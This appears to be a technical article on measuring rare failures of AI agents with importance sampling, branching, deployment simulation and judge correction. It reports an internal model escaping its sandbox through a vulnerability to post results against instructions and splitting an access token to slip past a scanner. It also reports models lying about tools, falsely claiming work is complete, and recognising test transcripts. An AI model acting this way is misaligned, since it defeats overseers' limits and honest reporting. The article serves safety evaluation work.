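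A tester can therefore combine the two methods by saving a snapshot at the switch and running R continuations of the ordinary agent, each with 1/R of the snapshot's weight. Suppose the coding agent obtains production credentials through one decision, and the tester raises its chance of doing so from 2% to 40%. Each state in which it has the credentials then has a weight of 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. V is 0.01 at every such state, and the tester runs 50 continuations from each.

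With a budget equal to 1,200 full episodes, as in the earlier example, the tester can run 240 episodes, of which about 96 reach a credentials state. The relative standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.38 for branching alone. The error is lower because less of the budget goes to episodes that never obtain the credentials.

This calculation assumes that the altered agent obtains the same kinds of credentials in the same proportions as the ordinary agent. If the altered agent tends to find credentials that can't delete anything, the weights will correct the imbalance only on average over many tests, and a single test may be badly wrong. The altered agent's text also stays in the conversation, so the ordinary agent continues from a prefix it didn't write. The correction accounts for this as long as the weight includes every altered token.

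### Training the proposal

Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to tune their proposal, which is a problem if nobody has seen the failure. Yang and colleagues developed a method, iterative unalignment, that doesn't need such examples. It copies the target model and repeatedly adjusts the copy's parameters to increase a surrogate, a score that tends to rise with the chance of failure and can be calculated by a program even for safe runs. It subtracts a penalty for any difference between the copy's next-token probabilities and the target's, and strengthens the penalty if the samples' weights become too uneven. After training, the tester draws fresh samples from the copy and weights them as usual.

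The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone. The proposal would then also produce delete attempts without the permissions, but these only waste samples. A surrogate that leaves out some routes to failure is worse, because the proposal may learn to avoid those routes, which would give them huge weights.

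Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 rare events, most of them the appearance of a particular token in a text of up to 50 tokens. They chose these events because the true probability is easy to calculate. They took the model's probability of producing the token for the first time at each position in an ordinary sample, and added up these probabilities. Every sample contributes even if the token never appears in it, so they had reliable reference values for events as rare as one in a billion.

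For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probabilities to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 92 million. Even counting training, the method used about 950 times less computation, compared with 1,750 times less for 10-token texts.

The gain was smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the method used at best 35 times less compute than plain Monte Carlo, and when they could appear in any order, at best 11 times less. For the most common of the ordered events, which happened in 0.26% of texts, training made the method use about 59 times more compute than plain Monte Carlo. Training a proposal isn't worthwhile for a failure that would turn up in a few thousand ordinary runs.

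These results show that importance sampling can reach extremely rare events when the tester has a good surrogate. In most of the tests, the surrogate was the log-probability of the token that defined the event, and an agent's failure rarely has such a direct signal. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the texts were far shorter than an agent's trajectory.

### Methods that need only the model's outputs

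All of these methods require the probabilities that the models assign to their tokens. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from chemistry, transition path sampling, that works with the outputs alone. It aims to sample each text x with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(bφ(x)), where φ is a score for the rare property and b sets how strongly to favour it. Starting from one completion, it repeats four steps:

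1. Cut the completion at a random point.
2. Have the unaltered model write a new ending.
3. If the score has not fallen, keep the new version.
4. If it has fallen by Δ, keep the new version with probability exp(−bΔ), and otherwise return to the old one.

Token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance ratio because the target model writes every ending. This acceptance rule assumes that completions have equal length. If lengths vary, as they do across an agent's episodes, the tester has to multiply the ratio by the old length divided by the new one. To recover the ordinary distribution, Dorman and colleagues combined samples taken at several values of b with some ordinary samples and weighted each text according to its score.

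Dorman and colleagues also tested transition path sampling on TinyStories-8M, another very small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, transition path sampling measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Many of the hardest texts were nonsense in which one syllable repeats dozens of times. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, and the researchers expect only the order of magnitude of these estimates to be right.

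For an agent, the first two steps are restoring a random snapshot and running one continuation. But the method needs a score that rises gradually, and a yes-or-no failure has no intermediate values to guide it. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend a smoother substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. Successive samples also resemble each other, because each keeps the beginning of the previous one. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events with slightly more compute than their own method used, it found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

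*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, which samples prompts instead of continuations. It converts lists of random numbers into 40-token prompts, using the token embeddings of a small open model, and scores the target model's answers for severity, for example by length. It keeps the tenth of the prompts with the most severe answers, makes small random changes to their underlying numbers, and repeats the process at the next level. This is splitting applied to prompts, and each level multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

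Eshra and colleagues could therefore test commercial models through an ordinary API. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 1 in 3,000 of these prompts. This estimate used 3,700 prompts. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about one such response with that many. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

These rates apply only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, which it assembles without regard to meaning. Replacing the small open model that supplies the embeddings changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. To estimate an agent's failure rate across real tasks, a tester would need a way to make small changes to a task while preserving the distribution of tasks users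 bring.

### When no weight is available

Many APIs don't return the probability of every token, and some hide the model's reasoning altogether. If a tester uses such an API and alters the agent's behaviour, for instance with a system prompt that encourages recklessness, they can't calculate the likelihood ratio. Splitting is the better choice if the tester needs an overall failure rate.

If an evaluator writes the risky state by hand, for example by editing a transcript so that production credentials appear in a tool result, q is undefined because they didn't draw the text from a known distribution. They could treat the text as fixed and set q to 1, but the weight would then be the probability that exactly this text arises in ordinary use. That probability is tiny and doesn't cover the many similar states the evaluator could have written instead. Computing it would also require the probability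 of the invented tool result, which no longer cancels because the environment didn't produce it.

In both cases, the tester should report a conditional rate and describe the condition. For example, the tester might write, "From a state in which we had placed production credentials in a tool result, the ordinary agent deleted live data in 6 of 200 continuations." This rate estimates V(s) for that state. If the altered agent ran to the end, the rate describes the altered agent, not the target.

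Multiplying the conditional rate by how often such states occur gives the overall rate only if the handwritten state is as dangerous as the average real one. If agents obtain credentials in 2% of logged episodes, for example, 6 deletions in 200 continuations would suggest an overall rate of 0.06%. That estimate could be off, because evaluators usually write a state that looks dangerous, and a model may react differently to an edited prefix than to its own work. Evaluators can check the assumption by running continuations from a random sample of real states in which the agent has credentials. If the logs include snapshots of those states, evaluators no longer need the handwritten one to estimate the rate.

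## Continuing transcripts that another model wrote

Before a release, a developer has few records of the new model at work but may have millions of transcripts from the model it will replace. An evaluator can cut those transcripts partway through and let the new model continue them. The prefixes contain real requests and real files, which are hard to invent. But they are off-policy, so the new model starts from situations that the old model got into.

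### What the test measures

Let d_old(s) be the probability that the old model is in state s at the branch point, and d_new(s) the same probability for the new model. Let V_new(s) be the chance that the new model fails when it continues from s. Continuations from a random sample of old prefixes estimate

M = Σ d_old(s) × V_new(s),

whereas the new model's own failure rate is

P_new = Σ d_new(s) × V_new(s).

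The difference between them is

P_new − M = Σ [d_new(s) − d_old(s)] × V_new(s).

It is zero if both models reach every state equally often, or if the new model is equally likely to fail from all of them. It is large if the new model often gets into dangerous states that the old model seldom reached.

Suppose a new version of the imaginary coding agent is more careful with production credentials but also more persistent, so it obtains them more often.

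| | Obtains credentials | Deletes live data from there | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 2% | 1% | 0.0002 |
| New model, continuing old prefixes | 2% | 0.5% | 0.0001 |
| New model, working from the start | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0005 |

In the test, the failure rate appears to have halved, but it is actually two and a half times as high. Sampling more continuations would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. In principle, the evaluator could weight each prefix by a likelihood ratio, but over a long prefix the weights become too uneven to use, and weighting can't account for states that the old model never reached.

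The wording of the prefix may also matter. Even if both models arrive at the same files and permissions, they describe their work differently. If the wording affects what the new model does next, its V after a prefix the old model wrote differs from its V after an equivalent prefix it wrote itself.

### Simulating a release from old conversations

Williams and colleagues tested this approach on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

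1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from traffic with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have a grader model check that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses that contain each kind is the forecast of its rate after release.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concern misalignment, such as inventing tool results. After the release, the team scored the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic. It finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the real rates, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

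The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), counting only kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the results showed no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

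The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

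The simulation did no better overall than that assumption on the score the team had chosen in advance. It had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. Evaluators don't know beforehand which rates will change, so they can't rely on the simulation only where it works best.

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
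| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

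OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky prefixes more heavily and then correct for the bias. That correction would account for how the evaluator chose among the old prefixes, but the result would still be an average over the states the old model reached.

### Separating the environment from the prefixes

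A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the prefixes come from the wrong model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer prefixes from its own conversations. Write r(X→Y) for the misbehaviour rate when model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y, and r(X) for X's real rate. Then

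r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error of the forecast. Only the prefixes change in the first bracket, so it measures prefix error. The second bracket compares the same model on the same kind of conversation in the simulation and in the product, so it measures environment error. If one bracket is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

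With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight, probably because of the mismatched sampling pipeline.

The figure of 2.5 is encouraging for chat, but it comes from two closely related models answering similar users. Prefix error could easily be larger for a coding agent. The user's messages make up much of the state in a chat, while a coding agent creates most of its own state by choosing which files to open, which commands to run and when to give up.

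Prefixes from much older models add error. Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. That is a modest loss for prefixes at least a year old, so researchers outside the company can use the method with public data.

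Another advantage of real prefixes is that they don't look like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests. But those simulated conversations continued GPT-5.2's own prefixes, so the result doesn't show whether a model notices that a different model wrote the earlier turns.

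### Why one response is weak evidence about a long episode

Because deployment simulation replaces a single response, the old model has made all the earlier choices. In the coding example, the old agent writes a deletion script in 2.5% of episodes where it has credentials, and runs a finished script 40% of the time. Suppose a new agent obtains credentials equally often and is just as likely to run a finished script, but writes one four times as often. Its failure rate is

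0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0008.

An evaluator who regenerates one response at every step and counts deletions gets 0.02 × 0.025 × 0.40 = 0.0002, the same as for the old agent. The new agent's extra scripts appear in the regenerated responses, but the test ends before the agent can run them.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This reasonably supports using one response in chat, where many of the misbehaviours they track fit into a single answer. It provides little evidence about failures that an agent builds up to over dozens of tool calls.

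OpenAI now also uses simulation to compare agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio is more reliable than a forecast of either model's rate, because environment errors that affect both models equally cancel out. It could still mislead if Astra's real work involves risky situations that the simulated tasks rarely contain.

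### Inheriting another model's mistakes

A transcript from another model can also make the new model behave much worse than it would alone. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from other people pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the wrong goal. The newer models they tested showed essentially no drift.

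They then had the newer models continue for ten steps from points where GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Most of these models therefore fail often from GPT-4o-mini's states but almost never in their own episodes, because they never get into such states themselves.

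Some of the measured drift is the new model's failure to undo earlier actions. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most of the newer models put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. Someone testing for harmful actions would probably want the judge to assess only the new model's actions, and should decide this before the test.

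All the takeovers in the first experiment began from one GPT-4o-mini run, which the researchers picked because it had drifted. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prefix can change a model's behaviour, but not how often this would happen in a random sample of transcripts. In a hospital triage simulation, the effect depended heavily on the setting.

### Whether a model can tell that it did not write a transcript

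A model may also behave differently because a transcript doesn't resemble its own work. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all five sets of answers. Every model was more certain about the next token in its own answers than in another model's. Models with about 2 billion parameters did not show this difference, and neither did a large model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A less certain model spreads its probability over more possible outputs, so it might take unusual actions, including harmful ones, more often. However, the prompts were simple, and the experiments did not include agents, whose transcripts are full of text from tools.

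Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models, when asked, can tell their own output from a prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in the model's turns. This ability is called prefill awareness. The researchers took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or stealing a model's weights. They cut each transcript late in the episode, just before a misaligned step, had various models continue it, and then asked each model whether it had written the earlier turns. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said that it had not.

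That answer was correct every time, but the 88% doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself and couldn't test how often it would wrongly disown them. A model that denied all misconduct would do just as well on this test. Wrongful denials could realistically happen here, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on bug-fixing transcripts, as it did other models' work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a transcript if the fix had worked, whichever model wrote it.

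Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that did have a control. They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its position, and never disowned an answer that was entirely its own.

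In this experiment, detection depended mainly on style. The odds that Opus 4.5 would detect the inserted text rose almost fivefold when a different model reworded it without changing its argument. The detection rate fell to between 0% and 6% when the author of the insertion imitated samples of Opus 4.5's own answers.

Changes in behaviour depended much more on content. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual answer when the inserted text contained arguments against that answer, and the rewording made almost no difference to this. When the researchers replaced a whole earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without flagging the text in 28% of trials, and flagged the text but went along with it in only 4%.

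Formatting can make a transcript look foreign to a model regardless of who wrote it. When the evaluation framework Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a metadata tag that people could see only in the raw request to the model. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing them caused a 24-percentage-point change in how often it attributed chat transcripts to another source. In such cases the model has detected the evaluator's software, and its own transcripts might look just as foreign after passing through that software.

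Models seldom mention tampering unprompted. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations, most of which contained a turn from another source, and each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. When continuing the misconduct transcripts, Opus 4.5 acknowledged in about 48% of cases that the earlier actions were wrong, but most models did so in fewer than 10%. Acknowledging that an action was wrong also doesn't mean that the model denied having taken it.

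If a model recognises foreign prefixes, its measured failure rate could be far below the true one. Suppose it recognises a fraction a of prefixes as foreign and never fails after recognising one. If its true failure probability is v, the measured rate is (1 − a)v, which is 12% of the true value when a is 0.88. This is close to a worst case, since a model can recognise a prefix and still follow it. Asking the model whether a prefix is foreign may also prompt the recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B compares its earlier intention with the text only when it is about to say whether someone prefilled its answer. Menon and colleagues' results show that the test can also overstate the failure rate, because a foreign prefix can make failure more likely.

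### Tests built from real incidents

Some prefixes are valuable because something went wrong in them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found a vulnerability and made the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another incident, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised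 pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

Evaluators would have learned little about the first incident from older models' transcripts, which end soon after the sandbox blocks the agent because those models stopped there. An evaluator who regenerated one response at that point might have seen the new model try again, but would not have seen the hour of attempts that followed.

OpenAI built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had observed, and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also replayed a small number of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always lead to the same action, because of randomness and because it can't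 rebuild the environment perfectly.

If the incident does not recur in a replay, that is weak evidence that a fix worked. The evaluator should also run the old model from the same snapshot, as many times as the new one. If the old model misbehaves in 6 of 20 continuations and the new one in 4 of 20, the test has not shown an improvement.

In the sandbox case, the evaluator should cut the transcript just after the first blocked attempt, so that the new model chooses whether to look for a way around. If the transcript already contains half an hour of probing, the test instead measures whether the model will abandon a course it appears to have chosen.

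Incident tests also lose value once developers train on them, because a model that passes a test resembling its training may have learned that case without becoming safer in others. OpenAI revised the Astra system card after publishing it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. It also explained how a honeypot test, which tempts the model to misbehave, related to training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

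### Reducing the error

The easiest remedy is to use recent prefixes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more between weeks within a release than between consecutive releases. They had sampled traffic from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the latest traffic might have been better. Changes to system prompts during each release could explain some of the variation, so the evidence for using recent prefixes is only suggestive.

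A better remedy is to run the tested model from the start of the same tasks in a sandbox, so that it generates some prefixes itself. This removes prefix error for those tasks, and it doesn't take many runs to find out whether the new model reaches risky states more often. In the credentials example, 200 episodes would measure the new agent's 10% rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from the old agent's 2%. The evaluator could then multiply 10% by the failure rate measured from the old agent's credentials states, provided that the new agent behaves similarly in the credentials states it reaches itself.

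Comparisons between models and prefixes can show where the remaining error comes from.

| Comparison | What a difference reveals |
| --- | --- |
| The old model's new continuations and its recorded endings, from the same prefixes | Environment error |
| The old and new models, both continuing the old prefixes | A change in behaviour from those states |
| The new model continuing old prefixes and continuing its own | Prefix error |

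The same-model control in the first row needs only the old model, so it can be run before a release. It is more useful for identifying categories in which the simulation can't be trusted than for correcting the forecast. Correction would have helped for harassment, where the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast up by the same ratio changes it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But of the nine disallowed-content forecasts that have published figures for both models, the same correction would have improved only four and made another four worse.

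An evaluator can check for prefill awareness by asking the model, after it finishes a continuation, whether it wrote the earlier part of the transcript. Asking or warning it beforehand would change the behaviour under test. In Wang and colleagues' preference experiment, a warning about prefills made Opus 4.5 depart from the inserted position 17 to 45 percentage points more often. The evaluator should also ask the same question about transcripts that the model did write, after passing them through the same software, and should inspect the raw requests for stray tags.

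Finally, the evaluator can let the new model take several steps before the point of interest, so that the most recent part of the transcript is its own. Ten steps were too few for most of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, and a file or shareholding from the earlier model will remain, however many steps are added, unless the new model removes it. The evaluator also has to count any failure during these steps, because leaving it out would make the model look safer than it is.

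For the coding agent, this means branching at call 20 instead of call 40. Each continuation is then twice as long and less likely to end in a deletion, so the test takes more compute. But the new agent has to obtain the credentials itself, and if it does so five times as often as the old one, the estimate will reflect that.

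## How branched estimates go wrong and how to check them

Even if a tester restores every state perfectly, the published failure rate can be wrong because of which states they branched from, when they stopped or which results they quoted. The simplest mistake is to quote the share of branches that failed. For the coding agent, that gives 1% instead of 0.02%. Scoring every original episode avoids this mistake. Other mistakes are harder to spot because every count behind them may be correct.

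### Choosing states after seeing the results

Suppose a tester runs 20 continuations from each of 100 states, and V is 0.05 at all of them. The observed rates will still differ by chance, and the state with the most failures will have about four on average. Its observed rate will therefore be about 0.20, four times the true rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in experiments comparing several treatments, explains this overestimate by Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, the highest observed rate is on average at least as high as the highest true rate.

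When the states really differ, part of the leading state's advantage is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. Let σ be the standard deviation of the observed rates, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the average height of the best of K draws, in standard deviations. The leading state's observed rate then exceeds the average by σκ, of which

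(1 − h²)σκ

is an overstatement. In the example, h² is 0, σ is 0.049 and κ is about 2.5 for 100 normal draws, which puts the leading state at 17%. The true average is slightly higher, at 20%, because counts of rare failures are skewed. If real differences made up half of the variance, half of the leading state's advantage would disappear on retesting.

To correct the inflated rate, a tester can run fresh continuations from the chosen state and estimate the rate from those alone. With 200 fresh runs, the observed rate would average 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The inflated rate does no harm if nobody reports it, so a tester who only wants to know where to search next can skip this step.

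The same error can arise with a single candidate. Suppose a developer adopts a patch only if the measured failure rate falls, and the patch actually makes the agent worse by one standard error of the test. The patch will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the test overstates the patch's effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. The developer needs a second test, run after the decision, to estimate the patch's actual effect.

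Branching only from recorded failures also selects on the outcome, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose, in the credentials example, that a tenth of the credentials states have V = 0.1 and the rest have V = 0. In 10,000 episodes, about 200 reach a credentials state, about 20 of those states are dangerous, and two of the 20 lead to a deletion, so the true rate is about 0.02%. If the tester branches from those two states, about 10% of the continuations fail. Multiplying by the 2% of episodes that obtain credentials gives 0.2%, which is ten times too high because the two states aren't typical of the 200. If the tester instead scores the two episodes 0.1 each and every other episode zero, the estimate is 0.002%, which is ten times too low because it omits the 18 dangerous states that happened to end well.

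To avoid both errors, the tester has to branch from all states that meet the rule, or from a random sample of them, regardless of what happened next in the original episode. Incident records are still useful for finding failures, but testers can't use them to estimate a failure rate.

### Failures that the branches miss or count twice

If half of all failures never pass through a branch point, an estimate that adds up only the branched continuations will be half the true rate. Including the unbranched episodes removes the bias, but a rare route to failure, such as one through the deployment script, may not appear in them either.

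Bréhier and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be in a simulation of a particle that crosses between two low-energy regions through an upper or a lower channel. In their coldest case, the crossing probability was about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and about three quarters of it came from the upper channel. When they used the particle's horizontal position as the risk score, only 0.04% of the tests that found any crossings found them solely in the upper channel. Those few tests gave estimates thousands of times higher than tests that found crossings only in the lower channel. A tester who ran a hundred such tests would therefore probably report about a quarter of the true probability, and the results would look consistent.

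When the score was instead the particle's distance from its starting point, the tests divided about evenly between the channels. This is why it helps to run a test with two scores. For the coding agent, one score might track credentials and the other changes to deployment scripts. If the two estimates differ by more than their errors can explain, at least one test has probably missed something.

Pinterest runs a similar check when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that uses a risk score to choose which items to examine, then weights the results to represent all views. When the company updates the score, it calculates the estimate with both versions. The two estimates should agree within sampling error,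 and only the width of the interval should change much.

Double counting inflates the estimate. Suppose the tester branches both when the agent obtains credentials and when it finishes a deletion script, and every deletion passes through both points. Episodes reach the first point 2% of the time and fail from there 1% of the time, which gives 0.02%. They reach the second point 0.05% of the time and fail from there 40% of the time, which also gives 0.02%. Each figure is a complete estimate of P, so adding them counts every deletion twice. To avoid this, the tester can assign each episode to the first branch point it reaches, or treat the script as a further level and divide the weight again there.

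### When to stop

Suppose a tester runs continuations from a credentials state until the first deletion, then reports one divided by the number of runs. If V = 0.01, the first deletion takes 100 runs on average, but the reported rate averages 4.7% because the deletion sometimes comes very early. A deletion on the first run, for example, gives a reported rate of 100%.

The simplest approach is to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who instead keeps running until k failures occur can estimate the failure rate as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of runs. This estimate is unbiased when k is at least 2. Ending a single continuation as soon as it fails does not bias the estimate, because its score records only whether it failed.

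Stopping when the results look good makes the estimate too low. A batch of 100 continuations with V = 0.01 has a 37% chance of containing no deletion. A developer who keeps changing some irrelevant setting and rerunning the batch will get one with no deletions in fewer than three attempts on average. The developer should report every batch or, once the changes are finished, run a new batch of a size fixed beforehand.

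### When nothing fails

If 1,000 continuations from 20 credentials states all end safely, the 95% upper limit of 0.3% applies to the average V of those 20 states, even if V differs between them. But new episodes would reach other states, which this limit doesn't cover. If 14% of all credentials states were dangerous, a sample of 20 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them.

The table shows how this limit depends on the number of states when some credentials states have V = 0.1, the rest have V = 0, and all 1,000 continuations end safely.

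| States | Continuations from each | Largest share of states with V = 0.1, at 95% confidence | Largest average V over all such states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 50 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.0% | 0.30% |

Spreading the continuations over more states gives a much tighter limit, but finding each new credentials state takes 50 episodes on average.

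Finding no failures is informative only if readers know what rate the test could have detected. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit found none, and because they stated the threshold, readers can see how much that result rules out. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

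Some papers report a small positive number in place of zero. Williams and colleagues used (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N responses to avoid dividing by zero when they compared rates. For no failures in 1,000 runs, this gives 0.05%, a sixth of the 95% upper limit. The adjustment is reasonable for keeping a ratio finite, but the result is not an upper bound on the failure rate.

Several zeros in a row can also mislead. Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that learns which half-written texts to favour. On the request about drugs, which succeeded in 0.25% of 10,000 ordinary samples, the other method found no successes in five tests of 1,024 samples each, while ordinary sampling would have averaged two or three per test. Repeating a test with the same sampling method doesn't help if that method avoids a route to failure every time.

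### When the judge makes more errors than the agent

All of these calculations assume that the judge is right. Let r be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of safe trajectories that it flags by mistake. If the true rate is P, the judge will report an average rate of

rP + f(1 − P).

When failures are rare, f matters far more than r. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

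Suppose the coding agent's judge catches 90% of deletions (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe trajectories (f). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge's raw rate, the share of trajectories it flags, is too high whenever the true rate is below f/(f + 1 − r), which is about 1% here. In continuations from the credentials states, the true rate is also 1%, so the missed deletions and false flags cancel out. Over full episodes, the judge's raw rate is 0.12%, six times the true rate of 0.02%.

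Branching doesn't remove this bias. In a test with 1,000 episodes, about 980 never reach a credentials state, and the judge wrongly flags about one of them. That episode has a full weight of 1, so it adds 0.1% to the estimate, which is five times the true rate.

If r and f are known, the tester can solve the equation for P:

P = (judge's rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in r and f, which the tester has to estimate from human-labelled transcripts. They suggest first labelling about ten real failures and ten safe transcripts, then using the result to decide which kind to label more of.

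For an event as rare as the deletion, almost all of the uncertainty comes from f. To estimate an f of 0.1% to within a tenth of P, people would have to label about 2.5 million safe transcripts. Reading everything the judge flagged takes far less work. In the credentials example, the judge flagged about 11 transcripts, nine of them real deletions and two false alarms. Rejecting the false alarms lowers the estimate from 0.12% to 0.018%, and the remaining error comes from the tenth of deletions that the judge missed.

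To find missed failures, someone has to read transcripts that the judge passed. There are too many to read them all, but a random sample would consist almost entirely of safe ones. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that oversampling the items a classifier considers likely positives gives a tighter estimate for the same number of labels. Pinterest's system picks each item with probability proportional to

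(number of views) × (score^γ + ε),

and divides by that probability when it adds up the results. The small constant ε ensures that even the lowest-scoring item has some chance of selection. A tester can use the same formula with a trajectory's weight in place of the number of views.

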